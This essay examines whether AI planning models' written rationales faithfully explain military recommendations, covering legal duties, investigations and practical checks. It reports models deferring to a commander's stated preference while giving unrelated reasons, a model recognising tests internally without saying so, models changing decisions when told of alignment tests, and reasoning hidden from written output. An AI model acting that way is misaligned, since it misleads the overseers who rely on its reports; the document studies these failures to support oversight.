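Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that operators need predictable systems more than they need explanations. Wood compares an opaque AI system to a combat dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will behave well and when it won't. An animal psychologist might be able to explain dogs in general but still predict this one less accurately than its handler. Wood can distinguish six kinds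 of sniffing by a pet dog, and doubts that a written description could teach a stranger to do the same.

This argument is strong in the staff's case. An operator who had worked with the model for months might know that it tends to agree with the boss, and would discount its recommendation of B however well the paragraph read. Wood also warns that explanations can do harm by leading an organisation to believe that anyone can run the system, or by becoming a "check box" that officials tick before deployment. Explanations may also fail to reveal an obvious mistake. Wood describes two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marks the areas an AI system used as evidence for a Siberian husky, the other marks the areas it used as evidence for a flute, and the two maps look much the same.

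Planning staffs, however, may not be able to learn a model as a handler learns a dog. A handler works with the same dog for years and quickly sees when a prediction was wrong. Hegseth wants new models in service quickly, and a staff rarely gets such clear feedback. If every prompt mentions the commander's preference, the operator might not notice that the model is deferring to it, because frequent agreement between the model and the commander looks like good judgement by both.

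Explanations can also make a system more predictable, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found. The observers in that study were five other language models, and the researchers measured the gain in their accuracy as a share of the largest gain possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer whose accuracy rises from 80% to 85% has made 25% of the possible improvement. By this measure, the gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

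Explanations can mislead in individual cases even if they help on average. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the model's behavior wrongly. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Explanations improved predictions least on moral dilemmas of this kind, by an average of 6%. Rationales may therefore be least useful for predicting a model when lives are at stake.

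Wood's case is strongest against using a rationale as evidence of how a system decided, especially during fast engagements, when there is little time to read one. It is weaker against using the rationale as an argument, because a planning model's rationale, unlike a dog's behaviour, may contain claims about fuel or bridges that the staff can check before anyone moves.

### Plans that nobody can explain in time

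Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles*, an essay on the national-security website War on the Rocks, that the most valuable recommendations may be the ones that no system can explain. In 1863, General Ulysses Grant left his supply lines behind to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless, but it worked. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to produce plans that look as strange as Grant's, or as the move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake.

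In their view, the more original a plan is, the harder it is to explain in terms a commander already knows. A system could offer a comforting story instead, which they compare to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. They warn that this would create "an illusion of understanding". Demanding a true explanation would not solve the problem either, because nobody could verify it quickly enough in battle and the delay could give a faster enemy the advantage. If they are right, a commander who insists on a faithful rationale will reject some of the best plans.

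But a commander can benefit from a partial explanation. Even if no one can describe everything that went into the recommendation of B, the staff can still find out that deleting one sentence reverses it. Most planning is also more ordinary than Vicksburg. A model that compares two routes the staff drew up is not proposing anything beyond human understanding.

The examples are also all successes. Bad plans look strange too, so oddness doesn't distinguish a brilliant plan from a foolish one. Sherman could rely on Grant's record, and AlphaGo's move proved sound within a single game that had a clear winner. A planning model has no comparable record in real wars.

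Hill and Blair propose a substitute for explanation in which several independently developed systems would work on the same problem and the commander would see only the recommendations they agreed on, much as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations match. If the systems disagreed, a human would step in. This could work well if the systems make unrelated errors. Suppose two systems each pick the better of two plans 80% of the time. They would agree on the better plan in 64% of cases and on the worse one in 4%, so when they agreed they would be right about 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). If they always made the same errors, they would still be right only 80% of the time when they agreed.

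Different algorithms and training data would remove some shared errors, but the commander's note could still mislead both models if they read the same prompt. Similarly, two artillery crews can calculate matching firing solutions for a target whose position the observer reported wrongly.

Hill and Blair's premise is also a good reason not to show a rationale in the cases they have in mind. If a system can't give its real reasons in time, a paragraph of plausible ones would raise the commander's confidence without justifying it. The commander would do better with the recommendation, the system's record on similar problems, and a statement that nobody knows why it chose this plan.

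## What does an unfaithful rationale do to legal judgment and to later investigation?

A commander who relies on a convincing but unfaithful rationale has not necessarily broken the law of war, which judges a decision on the information reasonably available at the time. The judgment depends on what the commander knew about the model, how much time there was to check, and whether there was conflicting evidence. The effect on a later investigation is clearer, because investigators who assume the rationale shows why the model made its recommendation will probably correct the wrong fault.

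### Three duties and one standard

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on people who plan or decide on attacks. Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets, not at civilians who are taking no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target and avoid or reduce civilian harm. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States has not ratified it but accepts versions of all three duties.

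Suppose each course of action opens with a strike on an enemy depot that has some families living nearby, since choosing between two routes is not an attack. The commander has to judge the harm before anyone knows the result, so courts ask what a reasonable commander would have expected.

*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) traces this standard to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his judgment was defensible given what he knew at the time. Good faith is necessary but not enough, since in the later Galić case the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian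 casualties.

The Defense Department revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) explains that commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible steps to verify the target. What is reasonable depends partly on the time and resources available and on the risks to civilians and friendly forces.

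### Was it reasonable to rely on the rationale?

The commander can fairly argue that proportionality concerns the harm and advantage expected from the strike, not why a model recommended it. If reliable figures showed that few people lived near B's depot, the strike may have been proportionate even though the model would not have recommended it without the note.

Precautions are a harder test because they can require comparing targets. If striking A's depot would have gained a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, the commander should have had a good reason for not choosing it. The commander may have believed that the model had already compared the targets fairly, and the rationale encouraged that belief.

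Officers may rely on information from other people or machines, but the Lieber Institute commentary distinguishes considering information from relying on it. A decision-maker should consider all relevant and reasonably available information, then rely on whatever seems most reliable. A commander who reads only one paragraph has not considered all of that information.

Using a system known to be unreliable would count heavily against a commander. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander has a duty to disregard a system that consistently produces errors, and should stop using it as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability. An unfaithful rationale makes that doubt less likely to arise, because it gives a plausible reason for every recommendation. Research on this problem has been public since 2023. It would be harsh to expect every field officer to have read it, but more reasonable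 to expect the offices that buy and test the software to have done so.

The staff have less excuse. They pasted the note into the prompt, and the commander knew what they themselves preferred. Even without reading the research, they could have suspected that an adviser who is told what the commander wants may agree with it.

Lack of time can excuse an officer for not investigating a rationale. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to advise. Nobody could investigate a rationale in that time. A planning staff usually has longer, but an army can also create the shortage itself. +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, although the Israeli military disputes the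 magazine's account. If software produces recommendations faster than officers can check them, lack of time is a weak defence for whoever set that pace.

Contrary evidence may be the most damaging factor. If the intelligence officer doubted B or recent imagery showed more families near its depot, a reasonable commander would have looked again. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns of anchoring bias, in which a first estimate of casualties pulls later judgments toward it even when new information suggests a different figure. A statement that B poses less risk to civilians could have that effect without giving a figure.

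The Manual treats measures against cognitive bias as going beyond what the law requires. The Lieber Institute commentary disagrees, arguing that training or red-teaming (having a separate team challenge the plan) is part of taking feasible precautions when a force knows that a bias leads people to misidentify targets and that these methods reduce it. That seems right, and it could apply to models as well as people. For example, a staff that knows its model defers to stated preferences could easily remove the preference from the prompt before comparing two strikes.

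No court seems to have ruled on a commander's reliance on a model-written rationale. Trabucco and Larsen think it unlikely that commanders could escape criminal responsibility just because they used a decision-support system. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, see a widening accountability gap and want courts to adapt the rules on commanders' responsibility and on helping others commit crimes, rather than impose strict liability, which punishes people regardless of fault. The hard case is a commander who honestly and reasonably believed a misleading rationale, because holding that person criminally liable would come close to strict liability.

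### Do the duties require an explanation?

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the legality of an action in war often depends on "the veracity of a proffered explanation", and that an opaque model leaves the commander without one. A commander can't easily make the honest judgment that distinction requires about facts that only the system has processed. When assessing proportionality, the commander may not know how the system weighed civilian harm against military advantage, and so loses some control over the assessment. Precautions include verifying the target, which is difficult without knowing what information pointed to it and how much weight that information received.

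Sullivan also criticises the American-led political declaration on military AI of 2023, whose wording on transparency is nearly the same as the traceable principle's. In Sullivan's view, that wording covers what went into making the model but not the model itself.

A model-written rationale supplies only part of the explanation Sullivan asks for. It can name facts for the staff to check, but they can't rely on it to show how much each fact influenced the model's output. It also stays fixed once written, whereas the duty to take constant care to spare civilians continues as conditions change. Sullivan's argument requires the explanation to be true, so a plausible but false one is not enough.

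Sullivan's argument probably goes too far in one respect, because a commander can verify a depot from imagery and other intelligence without knowing how a model found it, just as police can confirm an anonymous tip. The model's weighting also matters less if the commander personally weighs the harm against the advantage. Explainability becomes essential when the commander relies on the recommendation instead of verifying the target and weighing the harm.

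Some displays give a commander little information for judging proportionality. Trabucco and Larsen reproduce a Palantir demonstration with three courses of action against a target: an F-16 in 18 minutes, rocket artillery in 7 minutes, or a ground team in 2 hours and 15 minutes. The entries include details such as weapons, distance, readiness and personnel, but nothing about civilians. If a language model added a sentence about low civilian risk to such a screen, that sentence might be the only information there that concerned proportionality.

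### The Red Cross's position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that decision-support systems can be useful and may reduce civilian harm. But in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (11 April 2025), it insists that the law binds the people using a system, and that they must make the legal determinations themselves. Someone who launches an attack solely on a system's output is acting as a "human rubber stamp". Users should never treat the output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and should compare it with all other reasonably available intelligence.

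The ICRC also recommends interfaces that let users understand "the causal link between inputs and outputs", along with the weight and age of the underlying data. The staff's rationale doesn't do this, because it lists two inputs and omits the one that changed the answer. A line on the screen stating that the system would recommend A without the commander's note would be far more useful. No current method can show every causal link in a large language model, but the ICRC's recommendation is still a sensible direction for designers. It is not law, and the ICRC calls its list preliminary, although parts of the list restate existing duties.

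Two of the other recommendations suit this problem well. One is to slow down at certain points in planning to leave time for thought. The other is to review each use afterwards, including how people responded to the output, and to suspend a system with serious faults until developers have fixed and retested it, which depends on the review finding the right fault.

### What a saved rationale proves

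Suppose the commander approves B and the strike kills far more villagers than anyone expected. Investigators read the paragraph about supply and civilian risk in the file, conclude that the model recommended B because of a poor population estimate, and recommend better population data. The estimate may well need fixing, but the model would have recommended A from the same estimate if the prompt hadn't included the note. The next staff will have better data but will still paste their commander's preference into the prompt, and the model will probably recommend what the commander prefers again.

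The mistake can spread through a whole reporting system. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* proposes that units document AI flaws and user mistakes as they already do mishaps. This is a good idea, but if officers classify each incident by the model's rationale, the database could record a hundred cases of deference as unrelated errors about roads, fuel and population.

Investigators should still keep the rationale, because it is excellent evidence of what the commander read, which they need to judge whether the commander acted reasonably on the information available. It also lists claims they can check. But it is weak evidence of why the model chose B, and only partial evidence of why the commander did, since the commander may have had other reasons or barely read it.

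Finding the model's reason takes other records.

| Record | What it would reveal in the staff's case |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including pasted notes and any hidden instructions from the vendor | That the note was there |
| Retrieved data, as it stood that day | Which road survey and population estimate the model used |
| Exact model version | Which model to run again |
| Settings, including the level of randomness | How to reproduce the original conditions |
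| Every answer, including discarded ones | Whether the staff kept asking until it got B |

The Cove article proposes that units record the model, its stated confidence, how they verified the target, and any doubts about the training data. These records would help investigators, but neither they nor a rationale saved to meet the HALO Act's proposed requirement for decision logic would preserve the note.

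### Rerunning the decision

The records show that the note could have affected the recommendation. To find out whether it did, investigators have to rerun the saved prompt with and without the note. They should also try replacing it with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, because even harmless changes in wording can alter a model's advice. Another useful check is to run a version in which the commander favours A. If the model recommends whichever option the commander favours, deference is by far the most likely explanation.

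One run of each version isn't enough when outputs vary. Suppose the model recommends B in 27 of 30 runs with the note (90%) and 9 of 30 without it (30%). The note raised the rate by 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points. With five runs of each version, the margin would be nearly 50 points.

Even a clear difference does not settle what happened on the day. At those rates, the model would sometimes have recommended B anyway. If the note never pushes the model away from B, the share of B recommendations that depended on it is

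(0.9 − 0.3) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 67%

There is about a two-thirds chance that the note was decisive in the original run. That is a strong reason to change how the staff writes its prompts, but it would be weak evidence for a criminal conviction. Turning off random sampling reduces variation between runs but may not eliminate it, because the servers that run large models can perform the same arithmetic in slightly different orders.

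A rerun also tests only what investigators think to change. If they don't suspect the note, they could delete each passage in turn. With 40 passages and 30 runs for each, that would take 1,200 runs, which is feasible but could miss two passages that matter only together. Investigators can't remove an influence that comes from the model's training by editing the prompt.

Replacing the model creates a more serious obstacle. If new models enter service as quickly as Hegseth wants, an investigation can easily outlast a model's time in use. Running the prompt on a successor shows only what the successor does. Investigators might wrongly clear the old model if the successor ignores the note, and a successor that follows the note only suggests that the old model did too. Commercial vendors usually control the models, so the department would need contracts requiring them to keep each retired version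 available to investigators.

Even without the old model, the saved prompt would show that the model had received the commander's preference. Investigators could then report the cause as unresolved instead of copying it from the rationale.

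## What can a commander rely on besides the rationale?

A commander can rely on checks that do not depend on the model's own explanation. The most useful check for the planning staff is rerunning the prompt without the note, which takes minutes and would show the note's influence. Opening the sources, consulting the model's record and asking a second reviewer can all catch a bad plan, but they would usually not show why the model recommended it.

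### Links to the evidence

Software can link each claim in a rationale to its source, so that clicking on "B has the easier supply line" opens the road survey. A good link opens the exact passage and shows who wrote it and when. The date can matter as much as the text. If the reports about Minab are right, a link to the old target record would only have confirmed that analysts had classified the site as military. The reader would have had reason to look further only after noticing the record's age.

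The evidence that links to sources help is modest and comes from civilians. Kim and colleagues found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people opened fewer sources when they also had an explanation to read, so it may be better to show staff the sources before the explanation. Nobody seems to have tested that order on a military staff.

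A commander can use links to check whether a claim is true, but not whether the model's selection of claims is fair. A model that is biased toward plan B can cite six accurate documents that favour B. If the commander asks for the same facts about both plans, in a table with a link in every cell, missing information about plan A is easier to see, but the note would still not appear in the table.

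The model may also lack access to the relevant documents. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) found that access to data was the main obstacle to using AI for ammunition resupply and air mission planning, because individual units keep much of the data in PowerPoint slides or their own spreadsheets. A model without access to a unit's spreadsheet may cite an older central record instead.

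Judging whether a linked document supports a claim can take ten minutes or more, so a staff short of time should start with the claims that would reverse the choice if they were false. CSET warns against giving a senior commander a tool designed to summarise reports for trained intelligence officers, because the commander may lack the background to spot errors and missed indicators. It is better for the intelligence officer to open the sources and brief the commander.

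### Changing one fact and asking again

A sensitivity test changes one item in the prompt and reruns it. Investigators can use it to explain a past recommendation, but a staff can also use it before the decision to learn which facts the recommendation depends on. For A and B, it could go like this:

1. Save the prompt and run it several times to see how stable the recommendation is.
2. Delete the note about the commander's preference and run the prompt again.
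3. Restore the note, then swap the plans' labels and their order, changing the note to match, in case the model favours whichever plan comes second.
4. Restore the original prompt and change one important fact by a realistic amount, such as the number of families along B's route. Do the same for the other important facts.
5. Repeat the changes of fact without the note, because a strong preference in the prompt can mask the effect of everything else.
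6. For each fact that matters, keep changing it until the recommendation flips, and record that value.

The results below are invented.

| Version of the prompt | Runs that recommended plan B |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 11 |
| Note deleted | 3 of 11 |
| Labels and order swapped | 10 of 11 |
| 20% more families along B's route | 9 of 11 |
| B's road carries half as many trucks | 9 of 11 |

The rationale gave supply as a main reason for B, but halving the road's capacity hardly changed the recommendation, while deleting the note reversed it. The staff now knows that the rationale is a poor guide to this recommendation, and can continue without the note.

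The flip values may help the commander more than any rationale. Suppose that, without the note, the model recommends A unless more than 400 families live along A's route. The staff estimates 350, but the true number could be from 250 to 450. The recommendation therefore depends on a number nobody is sure of, and the staff can send a drone to get a better count.

One rerun without the note is often not enough to show that the note changed the recommendation. If the model recommends B 90% of the time with the note and 30% without it, a single run of each version shows the reversal only 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). Running each version five times and taking the majority raises that to 83%, and 11 runs of each raise it to 92%.

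The table took 55 runs. A computer can do many of them at once, so the runs may take only a few minutes. Officers might need half an hour to write the changes and read the results, or less with a prepared template. They also have to keep each version consistent, since a prompt that halves the road's capacity but leaves the convoy's arrival time unchanged contradicts itself.

A recommendation that stays the same after every change can still be wrong, because the test checks how the model behaves rather than what the enemy will do. The staff can also avoid the problem with the note by routinely removing hints about which plan the commander prefers, while keeping the commander's stated objectives.

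### A record on the same task

A performance record shows how often a model has been right on a particular kind of task. The record has to be narrow to be useful. CSET gives the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. Likewise, a good record at summarising reports is little evidence that a model can compare plans well.

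A staff can rarely judge a whole plan right or wrong, but it can check some of the plan's predictions against what happened, such as convoy times, fuel use and whether a road stayed open. Exercises add cases in which umpires judge the result, though umpires can also be wrong. The resulting record will be strongest on logistics and weakest on what the enemy will do.

A record can also show whether the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence come true. The Brier score is a standard measure of how good such forecasts are:

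Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives ten convoys an 80% chance of arriving on time, and eight do. Its score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. If it had given each convoy a 99% chance, its score would have been worse, about 0.20. But calibration alone isn't enough, because giving every convoy the same 80% doesn't help anyone pick out the two that will be late.

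Probasco and colleagues recommend presenting probability figures as history rather than prediction. The screen could show that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, instead of showing a 90% chance of an uprising. A planner can then ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble the current one.

Showing people a probability doesn't reliably improve their decisions. In Cohen and colleagues' study, students who saw a probability for each option did no better on law-school questions than students who saw only the model's answer. Those probabilities came from the model itself. A record of how often the model had been right on the same kind of task might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

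A commander can read a model's track record in seconds, but a staff that scores two cases a week would need about six months to collect 50 cases. Even then, if the model was right in 40 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

### When the model is new

A record describes one version of a model, used with particular instructions and data. If new models arrive as quickly as Hegseth wants, a staff could reach its fiftieth case just as the model leaves service. The old record still gives a rough idea of what to expect from the new model, especially if both come from the same vendor, but nobody knows how much carries over until someone tests it.

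The staff can keep its old cases, with the original documents and outcomes, and run the new model on all of them before switching. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 36 | 4 |
| **Old model wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The new model is right in 43 cases and the old one in 40, a difference that could easily be chance. The four cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong deserve more attention than overall accuracy. If they all involve river crossings, officers who learned to trust the old model on them need to know before they use the new one.

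If the test cases are already prepared, retesting could take an afternoon. It would give a new estimate of accuracy and calibration on those tasks, and running the cases with and without a commander's stated preference would show whether the new model defers to commanders. Operators would still lack experience with the new model, and retesting would not show whether they check its work less because it writes better prose. Each retest should include some new cases, since a vendor that has seen the old ones could train its model on them.

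### What CSET advises

CSET's 2025 report is the most practical public guide for commanders on these systems. It recommends that they decide when, where and for what a unit may use a system, and keep that decision reversible as conditions change. Its example is the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that can fire on its own only if the crew enables that setting under strict conditions. A commander could similarly let a planning model check fuel tables at any time, but let it compare plans only after a retest and without stated preferences in the prompt.

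CSET also wants operators to learn in the classroom and through practice, starting in safe settings. Those whose work supports lethal decisions could take an exam and receive a formal qualification from their unit commander. The unit would need frequent certification and should share its performance logs with data scientists and testers. An exam for planners could include a prompt with a planted preference, to see who notices it. Most of this takes time before an operation rather than during it, although a new model may make some of the training outdated.

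The advice is sensible, but CSET has not tested it. CSET also writes that research has shown unfaithful explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations. It cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations in general did this on some tasks but did not show that unfaithfulness was the cause. CSET calls people "the last line of defense", which is in tension with its own warnings about automation bias. Relying on people in this way works only if other checks catch most errors before they reach the commander.

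### Writing down a judgment first

Before the software shows the model's choice, planners can write down which plan they prefer, how sure they are and which facts they based the choice on. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of step reduces overreliance.

A separate judgment also shows where to spend time. Suppose the staff picks the better plan 70% of the time, the model does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 62% of cases:

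P(both right) + P(both wrong) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

When the staff and the model agree, they are right about 90% of the time (0.56 ÷ 0.62). When they disagree, the model is right only 63% of the time, so those are the plans to examine more closely. If the staff had read the model's answer first and gone along with it, the shared answer would be right 80% of the time, the same as the model's alone.

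The calculation is too favourable if the staff and the model used the same outdated road survey. Officers, like the model, can defer to the commander, so they should write down their choice before anyone mentions what the commander prefers, though they may then feel committed to their first answer and reject good advice.

The main drawback is that the staff must do much of the work the software was meant to save. A ten-minute version might be enough for routine choices, but a rushed judgment is less likely to be right.

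### A second reviewer

A second model can review the plan in minutes, but two models may make the same mistakes. Vendors train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and both may receive the same wrong population estimate. Suppose again that each model picks the worse of two plans 20% of the time. Call *q* the chance that the second model is wrong when the first one is:

share right when they agree = (0.6 + 0.2*q*) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4*q*)

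| Chance that the second model repeats an error (*q*) | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (unrelated errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 80% | 92% | 83% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

The more errors the models share, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. A staff impressed by frequent agreement may therefore be seeing a sign of shared errors. The staff can estimate *q* by running both models on old cases with known outcomes. Using different vendors probably lowers *q*, and so does giving the second model the original data but not the note or the first model's rationale.

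People have knowledge that the models lack, but having another person sign off isn't enough, because automation bias affects teams too. A reviewer who has to make the best case for A has a clearer job than one who only has to approve the plan. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US research agency, runs a programme called REASON to develop software that challenges intelligence analysts' conclusions. Arguments on both sides also seemed to help people reject wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment, though the groups were small. A proper human review of a plan can take hours.

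### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model runs, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, which could reveal influences on the model's output that never appear in the text it writes.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into text. It uses two copies of the model. One turns an activation, *h*, into a written description, and the other uses only the description to produce an estimate of the original numbers, *ĥ*:

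*h* → description → *ĥ*

Training reduces the gap between *h* and *ĥ*, so a description that omits something important should usually score worse. This links the description to the computation in a way that an ordinary rationale is not. But training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a language model still generates them.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. The tool could also detect traits that the model had inferred about the user, such as occupation. In the staff's case, a description such as "the commander wants B" would be a good reason to rerun the prompt without the note. It would not prove that the note determined the answer, because a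 model can represent a fact without relying on it.

These tools are becoming more important because written reasoning may become a poorer guide. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

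A planner who uses a commercial model through a portal receives text, not activations, so the vendor would have to run the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of the tool for some open-weight models, and the department could experiment with those on its own. An automated alarm might work quickly, but a specialist would have to interpret it. For now, such tools are better suited to testing a model before it enters service, or to an investigation, than to direct use by a commander.

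### Planning over days and deciding in minutes

The US military's joint air tasking cycle, which plans each day's air missions, takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could greatly shorten it. If AI saved a day, the staff could spend two hours on checks and still finish 22 hours sooner.

| Check | With days to plan | With minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | Specialists open every source that could reverse the choice | One officer opens the decisive source and reads its date |
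| Sensitivity test | Staff tests preferences and facts, and finds the flip values | Staff uses earlier results, with perhaps one automated set of reruns without the stated preference |
| Performance record | Staff consults it and adds the new case | Commander sees a short figure for this task |
| Judgment first | Planners write a full comparison | The officer records a choice before the model's appears |
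| Second review | Another team argues for the other plan | A second model, if tests have shown how often it repeats the first one's errors |
| Internal activity | Vendor examines suspicious results | At most, an alarm |

A commander who has only minutes to decide should already know which tasks the model does well and have ruled out using it for the others. The screen could also leave out the rationale unless it contains a fact that someone has time to check.

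Even when planning is slow, a staff may not have time for every check. CSET cites General Colin Powell's rule that a commander needs at least 40% of the information to decide, but that waiting for more than 70% often makes the decision too late. A staff with an hour should start with the sensitivity test, then check the sources for the facts that turn out to matter.

### A faithfulness test before a model enters service

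The Defense Department does not seem to have published a test of whether a model's rationales are faithful. According to DefenseScoop (2024), in 2024 it hired Scale AI for a year to develop a framework for testing language models, including evaluation sets for military tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), an announcement by the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), describes 33 additional tools for addressing the risks of generative AI but does not mention faithfulness.

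The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, comes closer. It calls for testing "calibrated trust" and how people and machines work together. A faithfulness test would fit well in that testing and in the assessment framework that section 1533 requires.

Such a test could start with 60 planning problems from past exercises. Testers would make six altered versions of each problem, each with one addition: a commander's preference, a senior officer's opinion, an earlier decision, an outdated survey, a collapsed bridge or a harmless sentence. Running all seven versions of each problem ten times would take 4,200 runs (60 × 7 × 10), about a tenth of the number in Young's study of 12 models.

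Testers would first identify which additions changed the recommendation. Officers who had not seen those results would then read the rationales and predict what the model would recommend without each addition. If their predictions were wrong, the rationales would have misled them. A language model could grade the remaining rationales, but only after testers had compared its grades with the officers' on a sample.

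The results should list each influence separately instead of giving a single average, because a model's rationales may mention a collapsed bridge every time but a commander's preference almost never. They should also show how often each influence changed the recommendation, and how often rationales cited something that had no effect on it.

A small test can't justify a strong assurance. If testers examine *n* independent cases in which an influence changed the recommendation, and every rationale reports it, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of omission is below 5% only if

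0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires at least 59 cases. Being as confident that it is below 1% takes 299. Since an influence will not change the recommendation in every problem, 60 problems would be enough to find a serious fault but too few to certify a model as nearly free of one.

The prompts should look like ordinary staff work, because Chupilkin found that telling models about an alignment test changed their decisions. Testers should keep some problems secret. They should also include preferences against a plan as well as for one, since Hase and Potts found that training models to report one kind of preference did not carry over to the other. If the problems are written in advance, the automated part of the testing could fit within the 30-day target for every new model.

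In a separate exercise to test the people, half of the staffs would see the rationale and half would not. Testers would count the checks each staff skipped and the planted errors it caught, which would provide real figures for the break-even calculation. This exercise would take longer, so the department might repeat it only when a new model writes noticeably different rationales or the software changes how it displays them.

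A model that fails the faithfulness test could still be useful. If its plans are good but its rationales often omit the commander's preference, the department could remove such preferences from its prompts and replace the rationales with linked facts about both plans.
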